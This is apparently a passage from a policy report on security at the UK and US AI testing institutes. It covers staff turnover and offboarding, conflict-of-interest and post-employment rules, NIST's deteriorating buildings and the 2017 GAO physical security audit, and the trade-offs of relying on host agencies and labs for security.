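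AISI's team page from March 2025 listed Ilott as director, Jade Leung as chief technology officer, Ian Hogarth as chair, and Chris Summerfield, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal as research directors. Ilott moved to DSIT's senior leadership on 11 August 2025. AISI's careers page now calls Irving its former chief scientist and Gal its former research director. Leung stepped back from her full-time post at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

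Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced Ilott as interim director. AISI confirmed the appointment only after a journalist asked about it, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His official biography on the government's website, *Adam Beaumont*, still listed him as interim director in March 2026. In August 2026 the government named Henry de Zoete as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). AISI had gone about a year without a permanent director.

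The British moves have been less damaging than the American ones, because most of the people have stayed close to government. Ilott went on to lead the AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung became AISI's vice-chair and an adviser to the same taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. De Zoete, who helped set up the institute as the prime minister's adviser, left government in July 2024 for an Oxford University research programme, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Burnikell has worked at AISI and its predecessor taskforce since 2023. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, lists several leadership jobs there, including running the technical research teams.

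People who stay in government can still answer questions about a system they set up, and the Official Secrets Act and civil service rules still apply to them. But a move within government is easier to overlook than a resignation, because the person keeps a government email address and may keep the same pass. A vice-chair needs to know an institute's strategy but has little need for the keys a chief technology officer might hold.

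The closest published figure to a turnover rate for AISI is the one for DSIT's core department. In 2025–26, 12.8 per cent of the core department's staff left, down from 13.6 per cent the year before, and 6.3 per cent left the civil service altogether. These figures cover about 3,600 people, most of them in ordinary civil service jobs. AISI's rate could be higher, because labs compete for its staff, or lower, because many of its staff joined recently. Median length of service would also be hard to interpret. The institute opened in November 2023 and has grown quickly, so the median would be short even if nobody had left.

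In an organisation of stable size, the number of people who leave each year is the number of staff divided by their average stay in years. If 12.8 per cent of staff leave each year, the average stay is 7.8 years. The other two rows in the next table are assumptions.

| Average stay | Leavers a year from 100 staff | Former staff after five years | Leavers a year from 40 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 years (DSIT's rate) | 13 | 64 | 5 |
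| 4 years | 25 | 125 | 10 |
| 2 years | 50 | 250 | 20 |

With two-year appointments, an institute of 100 would have 250 former employees after five years, most of whom would have known something confidential. It would also have to close a departing employee's accounts about once a week.

### From the first day to the last

When an engineer joins an institute from a lab on a two-year appointment, the first danger is that the institute might grant access in the opening weeks, before background checks finish. A foreign recruit's references and employment history can take time to confirm, and a false recruit would want to work quickly. If the institute limits the engineer to open-weight models and published tools until the checks finish, a hiring mistake would do little harm.

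An engineer may change projects several times in two years. Each project needs its own permissions, such as access to one lab's model, a shared folder of weapons questions or a cloud account. Managers notice a missing permission at once because the work stops, but nobody notices an extra one. If the engineer started a new project every three months and nobody removed old permissions, they would hold eight sets after two years while needing one or two. An intruder who stole their password could then reach far more than the current project.

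Staff who change jobs within government can also keep access they no longer need. AIDAQ's conference biography *Konstantin Sietzy* says that one AISI deputy director ran the institute's talent and operations, built the government's £500 million fund for investing in AI companies, and then led an AISI research unit. Such moves are normal in the civil service, and there is no suggestion that he kept access he should have lost. An institute needs to review a person's access rights at each move, not only when they resign.

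Some systems depend on one person. An engineer might write the software that sends thousands of requests to an unreleased model and store the lab's access key inside it. When the engineer leaves, the IT team closes their account, but the software keeps running with the same key. Nobody knows who should update it, whether it still needs the key, or what its normal traffic looks like. A successor may be afraid to turn it off in case a test depends on it. An institute therefore needs to assign each system and key to a named person before anyone leaves.

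On an engineer's last day, the institute has to collect their laptop and pass and close all their accounts, including those on systems that the host department runs. It also has to tell each lab to cancel keys in the engineer's name, because it cannot cancel keys on a lab's own servers. Any of these steps can be missed if the institute, the host and the lab each expect another to do it. The problem is worse when the engineer is on loan, because two employers are involved.

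One advantage of a term appointment is that the institute knows the leaving date from the start and can set accounts to expire automatically unless a manager extends them. With a sudden dismissal, as in Burns's removal and the probationary dismissals, security staff may learn of the departure at the same time as the person leaving, or later.

An engineer who tested one lab's unreleased model and then joined its main competitor would still know how the model performed, which attacks defeated its safeguards and perhaps something about how the lab trained it. Most of this loses value within months, as the lab releases the model and fixes its weaknesses, but knowledge of a training method could stay useful for longer.

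Closing leavers' accounts properly is cheap. If each departure took two days of staff time, a 40-person institute with 20 leavers a year would need 40 working days, or about $38,000 at the earlier rate of $940 a day. That is less than 0.4 per cent of CAISI's appropriation, so lack of money is a poor excuse for not doing it. It is harder to keep an accurate list of who has access to what and to give someone the authority to insist that accounts are closed.

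### Documented failures

Nobody has publicly documented any of these failures at CAISI or AISI. This is only mildly reassuring, because small institutes may not discover every incident and neither CAISI nor AISI has published an audit of former staff's access.

The closest documented finding concerns DSIT, the department that hosts AISI and on which it relies. The government's internal auditors gave DSIT an overall opinion of "moderate" for 2025–26 and reported that "the departure of experienced personnel has affected the stability of the control framework". They were discussing the transfer of two agencies into DSIT, not AISI specifically, but they did connect staff departures with weaker controls in the department. DSIT and the auditors agreed 73 actions to address the risks they identified, and nine more for one of the transferred agencies.

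The April 2026 breach of Mythos Preview, a lab's model, happened through a contractor with permission to use it. The problem was that other people could use the contractor's access. A testing institute could be breached the same way if a consultant or visiting researcher shared a login to save time.

Late removal of access has caused damage at other organisations. In 2022 the payments company Block disclosed that a former employee had downloaded reports containing customers' information after leaving the company. The employee had used the reports regularly in their old job. US prosecutors allege that in February 2025 a company that hosts federal agencies' data dismissed two brothers, and that one of them still had a working account and deleted about 96 government databases soon afterwards. According to the prosecutors, the brothers had earlier convictions for computer crimes, so checks before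 hiring had failed to keep them out.

These cases are good evidence that late offboarding can cause serious harm, but not that temporary staff are more likely to steal. They concern the minutes or months after someone left, and a permanent employee who resigned would pose the same risk. An institute with short appointments faces this risk more often because its staff leave more often.

### Conflicts of interest and jobs after leaving

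The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) checks for conflicts of interest when people join, and requires staff to declare a potential conflict as soon as they know of one. Line managers review the declarations and agree any restrictions. Senior civil servants also complete a declaration every year, even if they have nothing to report. For 2025–26, DSIT listed six senior staff with paid outside jobs, none of them at a frontier lab. One was de Zoete, then the department's investment and AI adviser, who had a paid position with ImpactEd Group. The list does not cover junior staff, although a junior tester may know more about a lab's weaknesses than a director.

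US law is stricter on paper. It is a crime for federal employees to take part in decisions that would affect their own financial interests, including shares in a lab. A recruit from Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore have to sell their shares or stay out of matters affecting the company. If the shares could multiply in value at a stock market listing, selling them to join CAISI may cost the recruit far more than the lost salary.

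The usual remedy is recusal, which keeps a former lab employee away from that lab's models. It works well against favouritism but much less well against leaks, because the person then spends all their time on models from their former employer's competitors and may go back to that employer in two years. An institute concerned about both problems would want former lab staff to work on open-weight models or general methods for a while. CAISI may be too small for that. If a team had four biology specialists, two of them from the same lab, recusal alone would leave only two to test that lab's models.

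Rules on the jobs staff take after leaving mostly deal with influence over government. Britain's Business Appointment Rules cover senior civil servants for up to two years after they leave and more junior staff for up to one year. They are meant to stop people and their new employers from gaining an unfair advantage from inside knowledge. Staff discuss with their manager whether they need to apply, and the department's human resources team assesses each application.

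In 2025–26, DSIT received 33 applications and approved them all, 12 of them with conditions. It recorded no breaches, but it would also have recorded none if nobody had checked. If 6.3 per cent of its roughly 3,600 staff left the civil service, about 230 people left and only one in seven of them applied. Many of the others will have retired or moved to jobs unrelated to their old work. But the system depends on leavers and managers recognising when an application is necessary. It also depends on leavers telling their new employers about any conditions, because the department sends its letter only to the leaver. A lab that hired a former tester might never learn that restrictions existed.

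In the US, a former federal employee may not represent a new employer to the government on specific matters they worked on, and senior officials are also restricted for one year in contacting their old agency. Neither rule stops someone from joining a competitor of a lab they tested. A separate law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information. This gives the labs some protection, but it is hard to prove that an engineer used something they remembered.

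Some institute staff do move to labs. Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving CAISI, which had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI while she was director. There is no evidence that she shared anything improperly, and her new job was not in model training. Labs also accept similar risks every week as staff move between them. California, where most labs have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that prevent employees from joining a competitor. When the researcher Josh Engels left Google DeepMind in 2026 for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates models, he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). Most institute testers would have much less to pass on about training methods than a DeepMind researcher who joined OpenAI, but they might know how several labs' unreleased models compare, which few employees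 of any one lab know.

A lab could limit the damage by asking the institute to name the people working on its model and keep them off competitors' unreleased models during that work. With five labs and a staff of 40, CAISI could do this only for a few of the most sensitive tests.

### The case for rotation

The main argument for short appointments is that skills in this field go out of date quickly. Someone who left a lab in 2023 has never worked on the AI agents that now cause the most serious incidents. An institute with only permanent staff would have to retrain them constantly or fall behind the labs it tests. Short appointments also attract researchers who would not take a government job for life but may accept half of a lab salary for two years out of interest or public duty.

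Long service is also a weak protection against theft. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he started selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow, with interruptions, for about two decades while working for the FBI. Both had passed the checks meant to detect them. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. He had joined in 2019 and, according to the charges, began copying the files in 2022.

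Employees who stay for many years can collect more access and learn which controls do not work. Staff rotation limits this if the institute removes access on time. A successor may also notice something odd in a system that the previous owner had stopped questioning or had reason to hide. Some banks require employees in sensitive jobs to take long holidays for the same reason.

Short appointments can also weaken security, because they produce more former employees who know secrets and give colleagues less time to learn how each person normally behaves. They also weaken the threat of losing a career, which deters some permanent staff. Edward Snowden had been in his last post for less than three months when he left with classified files in 2013, but he had worked for intelligence agencies and their contractors for several years, so his case is not a clear example of either short or long service.

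A small institute would probably do best to rotate its researchers and keep the people who control access. Two permanent employees, one to manage identities and keys and one to oversee staff arrivals and departures, would cost about $400,000 a year at the earlier rate. That is 4 per cent of CAISI's appropriation and 0.5 per cent of AISI's planned budget. They would know why each account existed and could close it even if the researcher who requested it had left long ago. Each would still need a deputy, because otherwise one resignation could leave the institute without anyone who knew the full list of keys.

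## The condition of NIST's buildings and its effect on security

CAISI's security also depends on its host agency's wiring, pipes, doors and alarms, many of which are old. In March 2026 NIST estimated that its most urgent overdue repairs would cost $678 million, and it had $75 million to spend on them that year. Its total budget had just risen by 60 per cent, but almost all of the increase was for other organisations' projects.

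Neglect of NIST's buildings has led to floods, power failures and ruined equipment, and similar failures could weaken security. In tests published in 2017, however, undercover federal auditors got into secured parts of both campuses, and they blamed uneven staff awareness and divided management rather than the age of the buildings. CAISI may also be less exposed than the rest of NIST, because some of its staff and probably much of its computing are elsewhere.

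### The National Academies study

In its 2021 appropriations act, Congress asked for an independent assessment of NIST's campuses in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. The National Academies published it in 2023 as *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs*. According to MeriTalk, a committee of about a dozen people met 12 times over 18 months. The committee toured laboratories, questioned researchers, reviewed NIST's data on its buildings and compared several of NIST's cost estimates with those for similar industry laboratories.

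The main measure was a condition index, which is 100 per cent minus the cost of needed repairs as a share of the building's replacement cost. A building that would cost $100 million to replace and needs $15 million of repairs scores 85 per cent. The Commerce Department's goal is 90 per cent for buildings its agencies cannot work without, including NIST's laboratories, and 80 per cent for most others. A score of 85 per cent would therefore meet the goal for an office but not for a laboratory.

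The National Academies committee found that 63 per cent of NIST's research facilities and 69 per cent of its other facilities missed these goals. These are probably percentages of floor area, because the committee's charts of the index use floor area.

A good score on the index means only that a building works as designed, so a 1960s laboratory in perfect repair may still have too little cooling for modern equipment. The index is also a poor guide to security, since a building with a leaking roof can have excellent locks, and staff can prop open a door in a new building.

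The committee blamed the decline on more than 20 years of inadequate funding. It also looked for mismanagement in NIST's facilities office and found no evidence that this had caused the decline. It endorsed, with some reservations, the office's recovery plan, which called for $300 million to $400 million a year for major renovation and construction, for at least 12 years, and $120 million to $150 million a year for maintenance. The total is $420 million to $550 million a year, and the committee thought the maintenance figure might be too low.

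NIST commissioned the study, supplied much of the data and would benefit from any funding that followed. The committee saw corroded pipes and damaged rooms for itself, so the poor condition of the buildings is not in doubt. Its estimate that bad facilities reduce researchers' productivity by 10 to 40 per cent is weaker, because it rests on what staff reported. Many of the examples concern measurements that small changes in temperature or humidity can spoil, a problem that matters much less in testing AI models.

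### Why the backlog figures differ

At least four figures for NIST's maintenance backlog have appeared since 2021. The best known is $834 million, which committee member Kent Rochford gave at a webinar in February 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*. Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says* (2023) describes it as the cost of returning buildings to their original condition, excluding modernisation.

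| Figure | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | House hearing, May 2021 | Overdue maintenance, not defined further |
| $1.5 billion | National Academies study, 2023 | Overdue maintenance and repair, in 2022 dollars |
| $834 million | Committee member and press, February 2023 | Returning buildings to their original condition |
| $678 million | Vanek, March 2026 | "Mission-critical" repairs, the first group of projects |

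The $834 million and $678 million figures measure different things, so they do not show that the backlog has fallen by $156 million. Vanek presents the newer figure as a prioritised list of essential projects, which presumably excludes less urgent repairs.

That mistake is easy to make because NIST had roughly $140 million for repairs, after routine upkeep, over fiscal 2023 through 2025, which is close to the apparent fall. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because buildings kept deteriorating and construction prices kept rising in those years.

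The gap between $834 million and $1.5 billion is harder to explain because both figures are linked to the same study. NIST's count includes projects to fix safety, environmental and accessibility problems, and the higher figure may include more of them.

Congress provided $128 million for maintenance in fiscal 2026, up from about $88 million. NIST expected to spend $53 million of it on routine upkeep, leaving $75 million for the backlog, compared with $34 million the year before. At $75 million a year, the $678 million repair list would take about nine years to clear if nothing else broke and prices stayed the same.

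NIST probably spends too little on routine upkeep to clear its repair backlog soon. In 2022 its facilities office estimated that it needed to spend $115 million a year on routine maintenance and repair, according to the National Academies. If that estimate still holds, about $62 million of necessary work is added to the backlog each year, so $75 million of annual repairs reduces it by only $13 million. Clearing the backlog at that rate would take more than 50 years.

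The $115 million is near the top of a standard range of 2 to 4 per cent of the buildings' replacement cost. If 2 per cent is the right figure, NIST spends nearly enough on upkeep, and clearing the repair list would take about ten years.

Vanek's slides describe the $128 million as in line with the recommended $120 million to $150 million for maintenance. But that range is in 2022 dollars, and if construction prices have risen by 4 per cent a year since then, its lower end is now about $140 million. The agency has also received no money since 2018 for major renovation or construction of its own buildings, for which the recommended amount is $300 million to $400 million a year.

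### Why NIST's budget rose by $690 million

NIST's total budget rose from $1,157 million in fiscal 2025 to $1,847 million in 2026. Community projects, also called earmarks, account for 96 per cent of the increase and pay for work at outside bodies such as universities. The table shows Gates and Szakal's breakdown in millions of dollars.

| Purpose | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's own research | 857.2 | 843.9 | −13.3 |
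| Earmarked outside research and community projects | 0 | 405.3 | +405.3 |
| Maintenance and repair of NIST's buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | +40.2 |
| Major renovation of NIST's buildings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earmarked outside construction | 0 | 257.9 | +257.9 |
| Programmes for industry | 212.0 | 212.0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,156.9 | 1,847.1 | +690.2 |

Funding for NIST's own research, the budget line that includes CAISI, fell by 1.6 per cent before inflation. The agency said it would protect its priorities, including cybersecurity and emerging technologies, and cut other areas. CAISI should therefore be relatively safe from cuts, but the teams around it have less money.

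Earmarks also create work for NIST. Its officials told an advisory panel in February 2023 that the agency had to award the money as grants and audit the projects without extra funds for doing so (Thomas, 2023, *Study Sounds Alarm on Decaying NIST Facilities*). One official suggested that earmarks might displace funding for NIST's own projects. The earmarks for outside construction totaled $258 million, but Congress might not have spent that money on NIST's buildings otherwise.

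### How a failing building can weaken security

Servers, alarms, cameras and electronic locks need electricity, and server rooms also need cooling. The National Academies committee reported that the Boulder campus lost power about once a month. At Gaithersburg, the central utility plant had backup generators for its own operations but could not provide any for the laboratories. Neither site's plant had reserve capacity. According to Thomas's account of the study, power failures destroyed a $6 million electron microscope.

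During a windstorm in December 2025, the Boulder campus lost grid power and a backup generator then failed. Boulder houses many of the atomic clocks behind the official US time. Batteries kept the clocks running, but some clocks lost their connection to the systems that compare them and distribute the time. Staff restored power with a reserve diesel generator. According to NIST, official time ended up about 4.8 microseconds slow. Most users would not have noticed, but laboratories and telecommunications companies that need extreme precision could have.

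No public report suggests that anyone broke in during the failure. The failure does show that a backup can protect one part of a system and not another. A controller with a battery could keep a door locked while the computer that records who opened it shuts down, or cameras could keep running without a network to carry their pictures to the guards. An intruder would then be harder to detect and trace afterwards.

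NIST plans to improve backup power at Boulder to prepare for wildfires. It is also replacing two chillers at the campus and starting to modernise the Gaithersburg utility plant, so some of the repair money will go to systems that security equipment could need. On days of high fire risk, the agency may let staff work from home or close the Boulder site. If a testing team worked there, its manager would have to decide in advance which confidential work could continue from home.

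Old network equipment is the most direct way the backlog affects computer security. Manufacturers eventually stop issuing security fixes for old devices, leaving weaknesses that attackers can exploit. In a list of priorities for fiscal 2021 to 2025, NIST estimated that its IT infrastructure needed $50 million to $80 million. The agency then made its facilities office responsible for the network and its overdue maintenance, but gave it no extra money to pay for them. New network equipment therefore had to compete with roofs and pipes for funding, and the National Academies committee recommended ending the arrangement. There is no public evidence that the arrangement has led to an intruder exploiting old equipment at NIST.

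Floods weaken security by forcing people to move. The tower of NIST's headquarters floods two to five times a year and the first floor once or twice, according to a NIST presentation. In February 2023 the agency's director said she had been "camping out in different places" since November because the building, meant for about 500 people, had basically shut down. In another building, mould from a leaking ventilation system forced out nearly 80 staff in 2018. They took almost three years to return, and the direct costs were more than $6 million.

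When staff have to leave an office quickly, they take laptops and papers to rooms that may have weaker locks, while repair workers enter the vacated offices. If 40 AI testers had to move this way, the institute would need to know where every device and document was before contractors arrived. NIST has not reported losing confidential material in either case.

Poor buildings also make secure rooms more expensive. NIST's plan for modernising its laboratories implies a cost of about $1,500 to $2,400 per square foot. At that price, a secure room of 1,000 square feet would cost $1.5 million to $2.4 million, a range that includes the $2 million assumed earlier. The comparison is rough because laboratories need equipment that an office for classified work does not. A room in an old building might also need its own power and cooling, and builders would have to seal or reroute any pipes and ducts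 that pass through its walls.

No classified room at NIST is publicly known to have failed because of the building around it. The closest example is a laboratory at Gaithersburg with steel shielding against electromagnetic signals, which some classified rooms also use. In 2018 a water main from the 1960s failed during heavy rain, and more than a metre of water built up behind the shielding and buckled it, even though the laboratory was part of a $10 million facility dating from 2003. The laboratory's experiment stopped for more than a year.

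### The 2017 test of physical security

*Physical Security* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is the best evidence on whether intruders could get into NIST. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, began the review after two incidents. In July 2015 a federal police officer caused an explosion while trying to make methamphetamine in a partly vacant laboratory building at Gaithersburg. In April 2016 someone with no connection to NIST got into a secured facility at Boulder and then needed medical attention.

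GAO sent undercover agents to selected buildings on both campuses during working hours, and they gained unauthorised access to various areas. Nextgov's *NIST’s Physical Security Falls Short, Undercover Audit Finds* (2017) reported that the agents could have infected computers or caused physical damage. The public version of the review leaves out the locations and methods. GAO warned that the results were examples and did not show how often an intruder would succeed.

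The auditors attributed the weaknesses partly to staff who did not know or follow the rules. About a third of the scientific and technical staff they surveyed had no experience of NIST's Security Awareness Day, which was optional. Staff in highly sensitive facilities had to complete extra training and reported seeing significantly fewer breaches of the rules. The training may not explain the whole difference, since those facilities probably also had stricter controls. But the extra training costs far less than a new building, and CAISI could require it of everyone.

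The survey mistakenly left out 626 people from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and two staff offices. GAO later found that the omission did not affect its conclusions. The laboratory does NIST's computing research, so the survey missed many of the people whose work was most like CAISI's.

GAO also criticised the way the Commerce Department and NIST divided security work. Commerce's Office of Security supervised the police and contract guards, while NIST ran the door alarms, access controls and cameras. The guards therefore used equipment that their managers had no authority over. The dispatch centre had no written procedures, and its staff had to learn on the job.

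Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since marked each as closed and implemented.

| Recommendation | What the agencies did | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Improve NIST's security plans and communication with staff | Added interim deadlines and a communication strategy | January 2018 |
| Bring NIST's risk policy into line with Commerce's | Issued a new directive with a way to coordinate | March 2019 |
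| Adopt a sound method for assessing risk across Commerce | Revised the department's security manual and required training | June 2019 |
| Evaluate whether one office should manage all physical security | Compared the options and kept the divided structure | January 2020 |

GAO closed its recommendation on the divided structure although the division remained, because it had asked only for an evaluation. The two offices acknowledged that poor communication between them had caused physical security risks, and said they had worked together better since 2018. The agencies did what GAO asked, and its closing notes describe new policies, training and coordination. The notes describe no repeat of the undercover tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether an agent could still get in.

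Better buildings would have prevented few of the problems GAO described. New access gates still depend on guards checking passes, and modern alarms on staff knowing how to respond. NIST's 2022 construction plan included $65 million for two gates at Gaithersburg and $50 million for a parking garage with a data centre, but the agency has received no money from its major construction account for either project.

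### Whether CAISI depends on these buildings

NIST does not publish a list of CAISI's offices. The centre has recruited for posts in Washington and San Francisco, where NIST has no campus. Some of its staff may work at Gaithersburg, about 25 miles from central Washington, but no public source shows that the whole team does. The finding that 63 per cent of NIST's research space is below standard therefore may not hold for CAISI's workspace.

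It is also unclear where CAISI does its computing, because it has not published an account of its systems. Unreleased models can stay on the developer's machines, but CAISI needs its own or rented computers to test open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. A small team with changing needs would normally rent from a commercial cloud. The table shows how much the location matters.

| Where the model runs | Effect of a power failure or flood at a NIST office | What an intruder in that office might reach |
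|---|---|---|
| Developer's machines | Testers lose their connection | Laptops, keys and notes |
| Commercial cloud | Testers lose their connection, but tests may continue | Laptops, keys, notes and any open cloud session |
| Server on a NIST campus | Tests stop, and water or heat may damage the server | All of these, and the server itself |

Cloud computing removes most of the risk to the machines, but an AI agent running in the cloud may carry on unsupervised if its supervisor's office loses power. An institute can prevent this by programming the test to stop whenever the monitoring system loses contact. That takes some engineering time but no building repairs.

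Even if no CAISI staff work on a NIST campus, those in Washington or San Francisco may still depend on the agency's network, including its email, accounts and file storage. The backlog in IT infrastructure could therefore affect CAISI more than the floods at headquarters do, although it is a small part of NIST's repair needs.

The buildings can also affect CAISI indirectly, by making NIST a less attractive employer. The National Academies committee heard that two early-career researchers had left a quantum imaging project out of frustration with their laboratory, and that one of them had left research. Leaks and equipment failures were particularly damaging for people on two-year appointments, who had little time to recover from a delay. People who test AI models on laptops have much less reason to leave over laboratory conditions.

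If CAISI left NIST, as some members of Congress have proposed, it would no longer depend on the campuses' pipes and power supplies, but it would need another host to provide networks, guards and secure rooms. Moving elsewhere in the Commerce Department would not necessarily change who supervises the guards, because a 2017 law already puts Commerce's Office of Security in charge of those at NIST. The new building might also be old. Commerce's headquarters in Washington dates from 1932, although the government has spent years renovating it.

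CAISI could also rent an ordinary office while remaining part of NIST. Forty people at 200 square feet each would need 8,000 square feet, which would cost $480,000 a year at an assumed $60 per square foot, before guards, alarms or a room for classified work. That would be far cheaper than repairing a campus, but CAISI would share the building with other tenants and have a private landlord and cleaners it did not choose. Moving would also be risky, because staff would have to transfer accounts, devices and keys while tests continued.

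### AISI's premises

AISI's main office is in London, in the government district around Whitehall, and in May 2024 the government announced plans for another in San Francisco. There is no public assessment of AISI's offices like the National Academies study of NIST, so it is impossible to say whether they are in better condition than NIST's buildings. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, estimated the maintenance backlog across public property at £49 billion or more. Most of that was for schools, hospitals and military sites, so the total is little evidence of the condition of AISI's London office.

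AISI does not need the laboratories that make NIST's campuses expensive to maintain. Most of its equipment is laptops and network hardware, and most of its computing is done elsewhere. It uses Amazon's cloud, and the government promised it priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers that includes machines in Bristol and Cambridge. A flood in Whitehall would disrupt AISI's staff but be unlikely to damage the computers that run its tests.

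As a result, the institute relies on more organisations, including the universities that protect the machines they operate. An office in San Francisco would be closer to the labs and their engineers, but a team in London would have to supervise another set of doors, passes and network connections. A tester's laptop in either city could be as useful as a server to an intruder who wanted a key to an unreleased model.

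## Borrowing security and holding fewer secrets

An institute can avoid most of the estimated $3.24 million a year for a full security operation by relying on other organisations. If its host department monitors its systems, the institute saves about $2.2 million on analysts and software, and using another agency's room for classified work saves a further $400,000. Testing models on a lab's machines also frees it from guarding model weights, a cost the estimate left out. But the institute then depends on organisations it does not control, which may run short of analysts, keep the institute's results secret or stop cooperating. It can also hold fewer secrets, which costs little but limits what it can study.

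| Arrangement | What the institute saves | Whom it depends on | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on the developer's machines | The cost of guarding weights | The lab | CAISI and AISI, probably for most closed models |
| Monitoring by the host department | About $2.2 million a year | DSIT in Britain; NIST, the Commerce Department and the cyber agency CISA in the US | AISI in part, CAISI probably for nearly everything |
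| Classified work inside a security agency | About $0.4 million a year, plus some cleared staff | The agency | CAISI's agreements with labs allow for it |
| Collecting less and deleting sooner | Little money, but a breach does less damage | Nobody else | New York State's testing programme, in an extreme form |

### Testing on the developer's machines

When testers query a model with an access key, the weights never leave the lab. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, call this black-box access. With white-box access, an evaluator can also examine the weights, the training data and the development documents. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internal workings. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, after consultation with 39 experts and with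 support from Google. It covers private evaluators, not governments, but a key stolen from a government tester would be just as useful to a thief.

They list seven security risks of outside access, and black-box testing largely removes only one, theft of the model itself. An institute that doesn't hold the model's weights still has to guard against stolen credentials, accidental exposure, leaked methods for bypassing safeguards, and access that continues after the work ends.

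Labs also share more than access keys with testing institutes. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to the models it uses for safety monitoring, according to CyberScoop. An intruder who studied the monitoring models might learn which requests they would miss.

When an institute tests an AI agent, leaving the model on the lab's server saves less than it appears to. The model produces each command there, but a computer at the institute usually carries it out. If that computer has a route to the internet, so does the agent. The institute therefore still needs its two isolation engineers, at about $400,000 a year, unless its agents also run inside the lab's environment, where the lab could watch every step of the test.

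Even in an ordinary black-box test, the lab can record the questions. A contract can forbid the lab to train on them, but the institute can do little to check. Testers normally cannot send classified questions to a commercial server. They also have to take the lab's word that it released the same model they tested. An institute can deal with some of these problems cheaply by holding some questions back, changing questions between models, and repeating part of the test on the public version. If the results differ greatly, the institute has reason to ask the lab what changed.

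The lab also decides whether a test happens. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to a New York Times article republished in Malaysia's The Star. By September Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI before launch, although it gave access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cited the Financial Times. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

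Anthropic had given no reason for the decision when ITPro published its article. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. In June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models, so pressure from Washington is another possible explanation. Nothing in the reporting connects the decision with the quality of AISI's security. In the Gordon-Loeb model, a director might spend more on protection for fear of losing the labs' trust. That incentive is weaker if access can end for reasons unrelated to security, because the spending does less to preserve access.

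### The quality of a host's defences

The best evidence on British departments is the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). Between April 2023 and July 2024, 35 departments and related bodies assessed 72 of their most critical IT systems, and independent reviewers checked 58 of those assessments. Basic controls had low levels of maturity across departments, including protective monitoring, which AISI borrows from DSIT. Officials told ministers that the risk to government was "extremely high".

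The auditors did not publish results for each department, so DSIT may be better or worse than the average. They also looked only at systems at the "official" classification level, not at secret networks. Their figures date from 2024, before the government's Cyber Action Plan of January 2026.

Staffing was a large part of the problem. In 2023–24, one in three cyber security jobs in central government was either vacant or filled by temporary staff, and in several departments more than half of the cyber team's posts were vacant. Seventy per cent of the specialist security architects in post were temporary. On the earlier arithmetic, a team that needs about ten people to keep two analysts on duty at all hours could keep only one with half its jobs vacant. UKAuthority reported in May 2025 that MPs who followed up the audit found public bodies had not kept pace with private-sector pay for cyber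 specialists.

Departments also told the government in March 2024 that they had at least 228 legacy systems, meaning old technology still in use. They rated 63 of these as likely to cause serious problems and had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228. The reviewers did not assess legacy systems, so their findings are probably too favourable. Legacy systems may affect AISI less than most bodies, because DSIT was created only in 2023 and AISI runs its tests in the cloud.

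A breach at AISI would also involve several organisations. Some departments did not understand how the Cabinet Office's security group and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, divided responsibility for handling incidents. Others were reluctant to share information about their incidents. AISI would need to settle in advance who calls the lab, who cancels the keys and who preserves the evidence.

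No public audit rates the services that NIST and the Commerce Department provide to CAISI, so the American evidence comes from other parts of the department. In November 2022 Commerce's inspector general reported that a team simulating an intruder had taken over an administrator's account at the Census Bureau, a Commerce agency, without the bureau noticing. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the Commerce Secretary's email. They also broke into the State Department, whose analysts discovered the attack because State had paid for more detailed logs. Neither case is strong evidence about NIST's network in 2026, but the second illustrates how much an institute can gain or lose from its host's spending decisions.

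Civilian agencies also rely on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which supplies shared monitoring tools and helps with serious incidents. According to press reports, CISA lost about 1,000 people in 2025, close to a third of its staff. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators now want to give it about $2.68 billion for fiscal 2027, an increase of roughly 3 per cent, including more than $60 million to fill critical posts. At $200,000 each, $60 million would pay for about 300 people for a year, fewer than a third of the number who left. The proposal also includes at least $5 million for testing civilian agencies' defences with AI. CAISI might be able to use this testing instead of paying for its own penetration tests.

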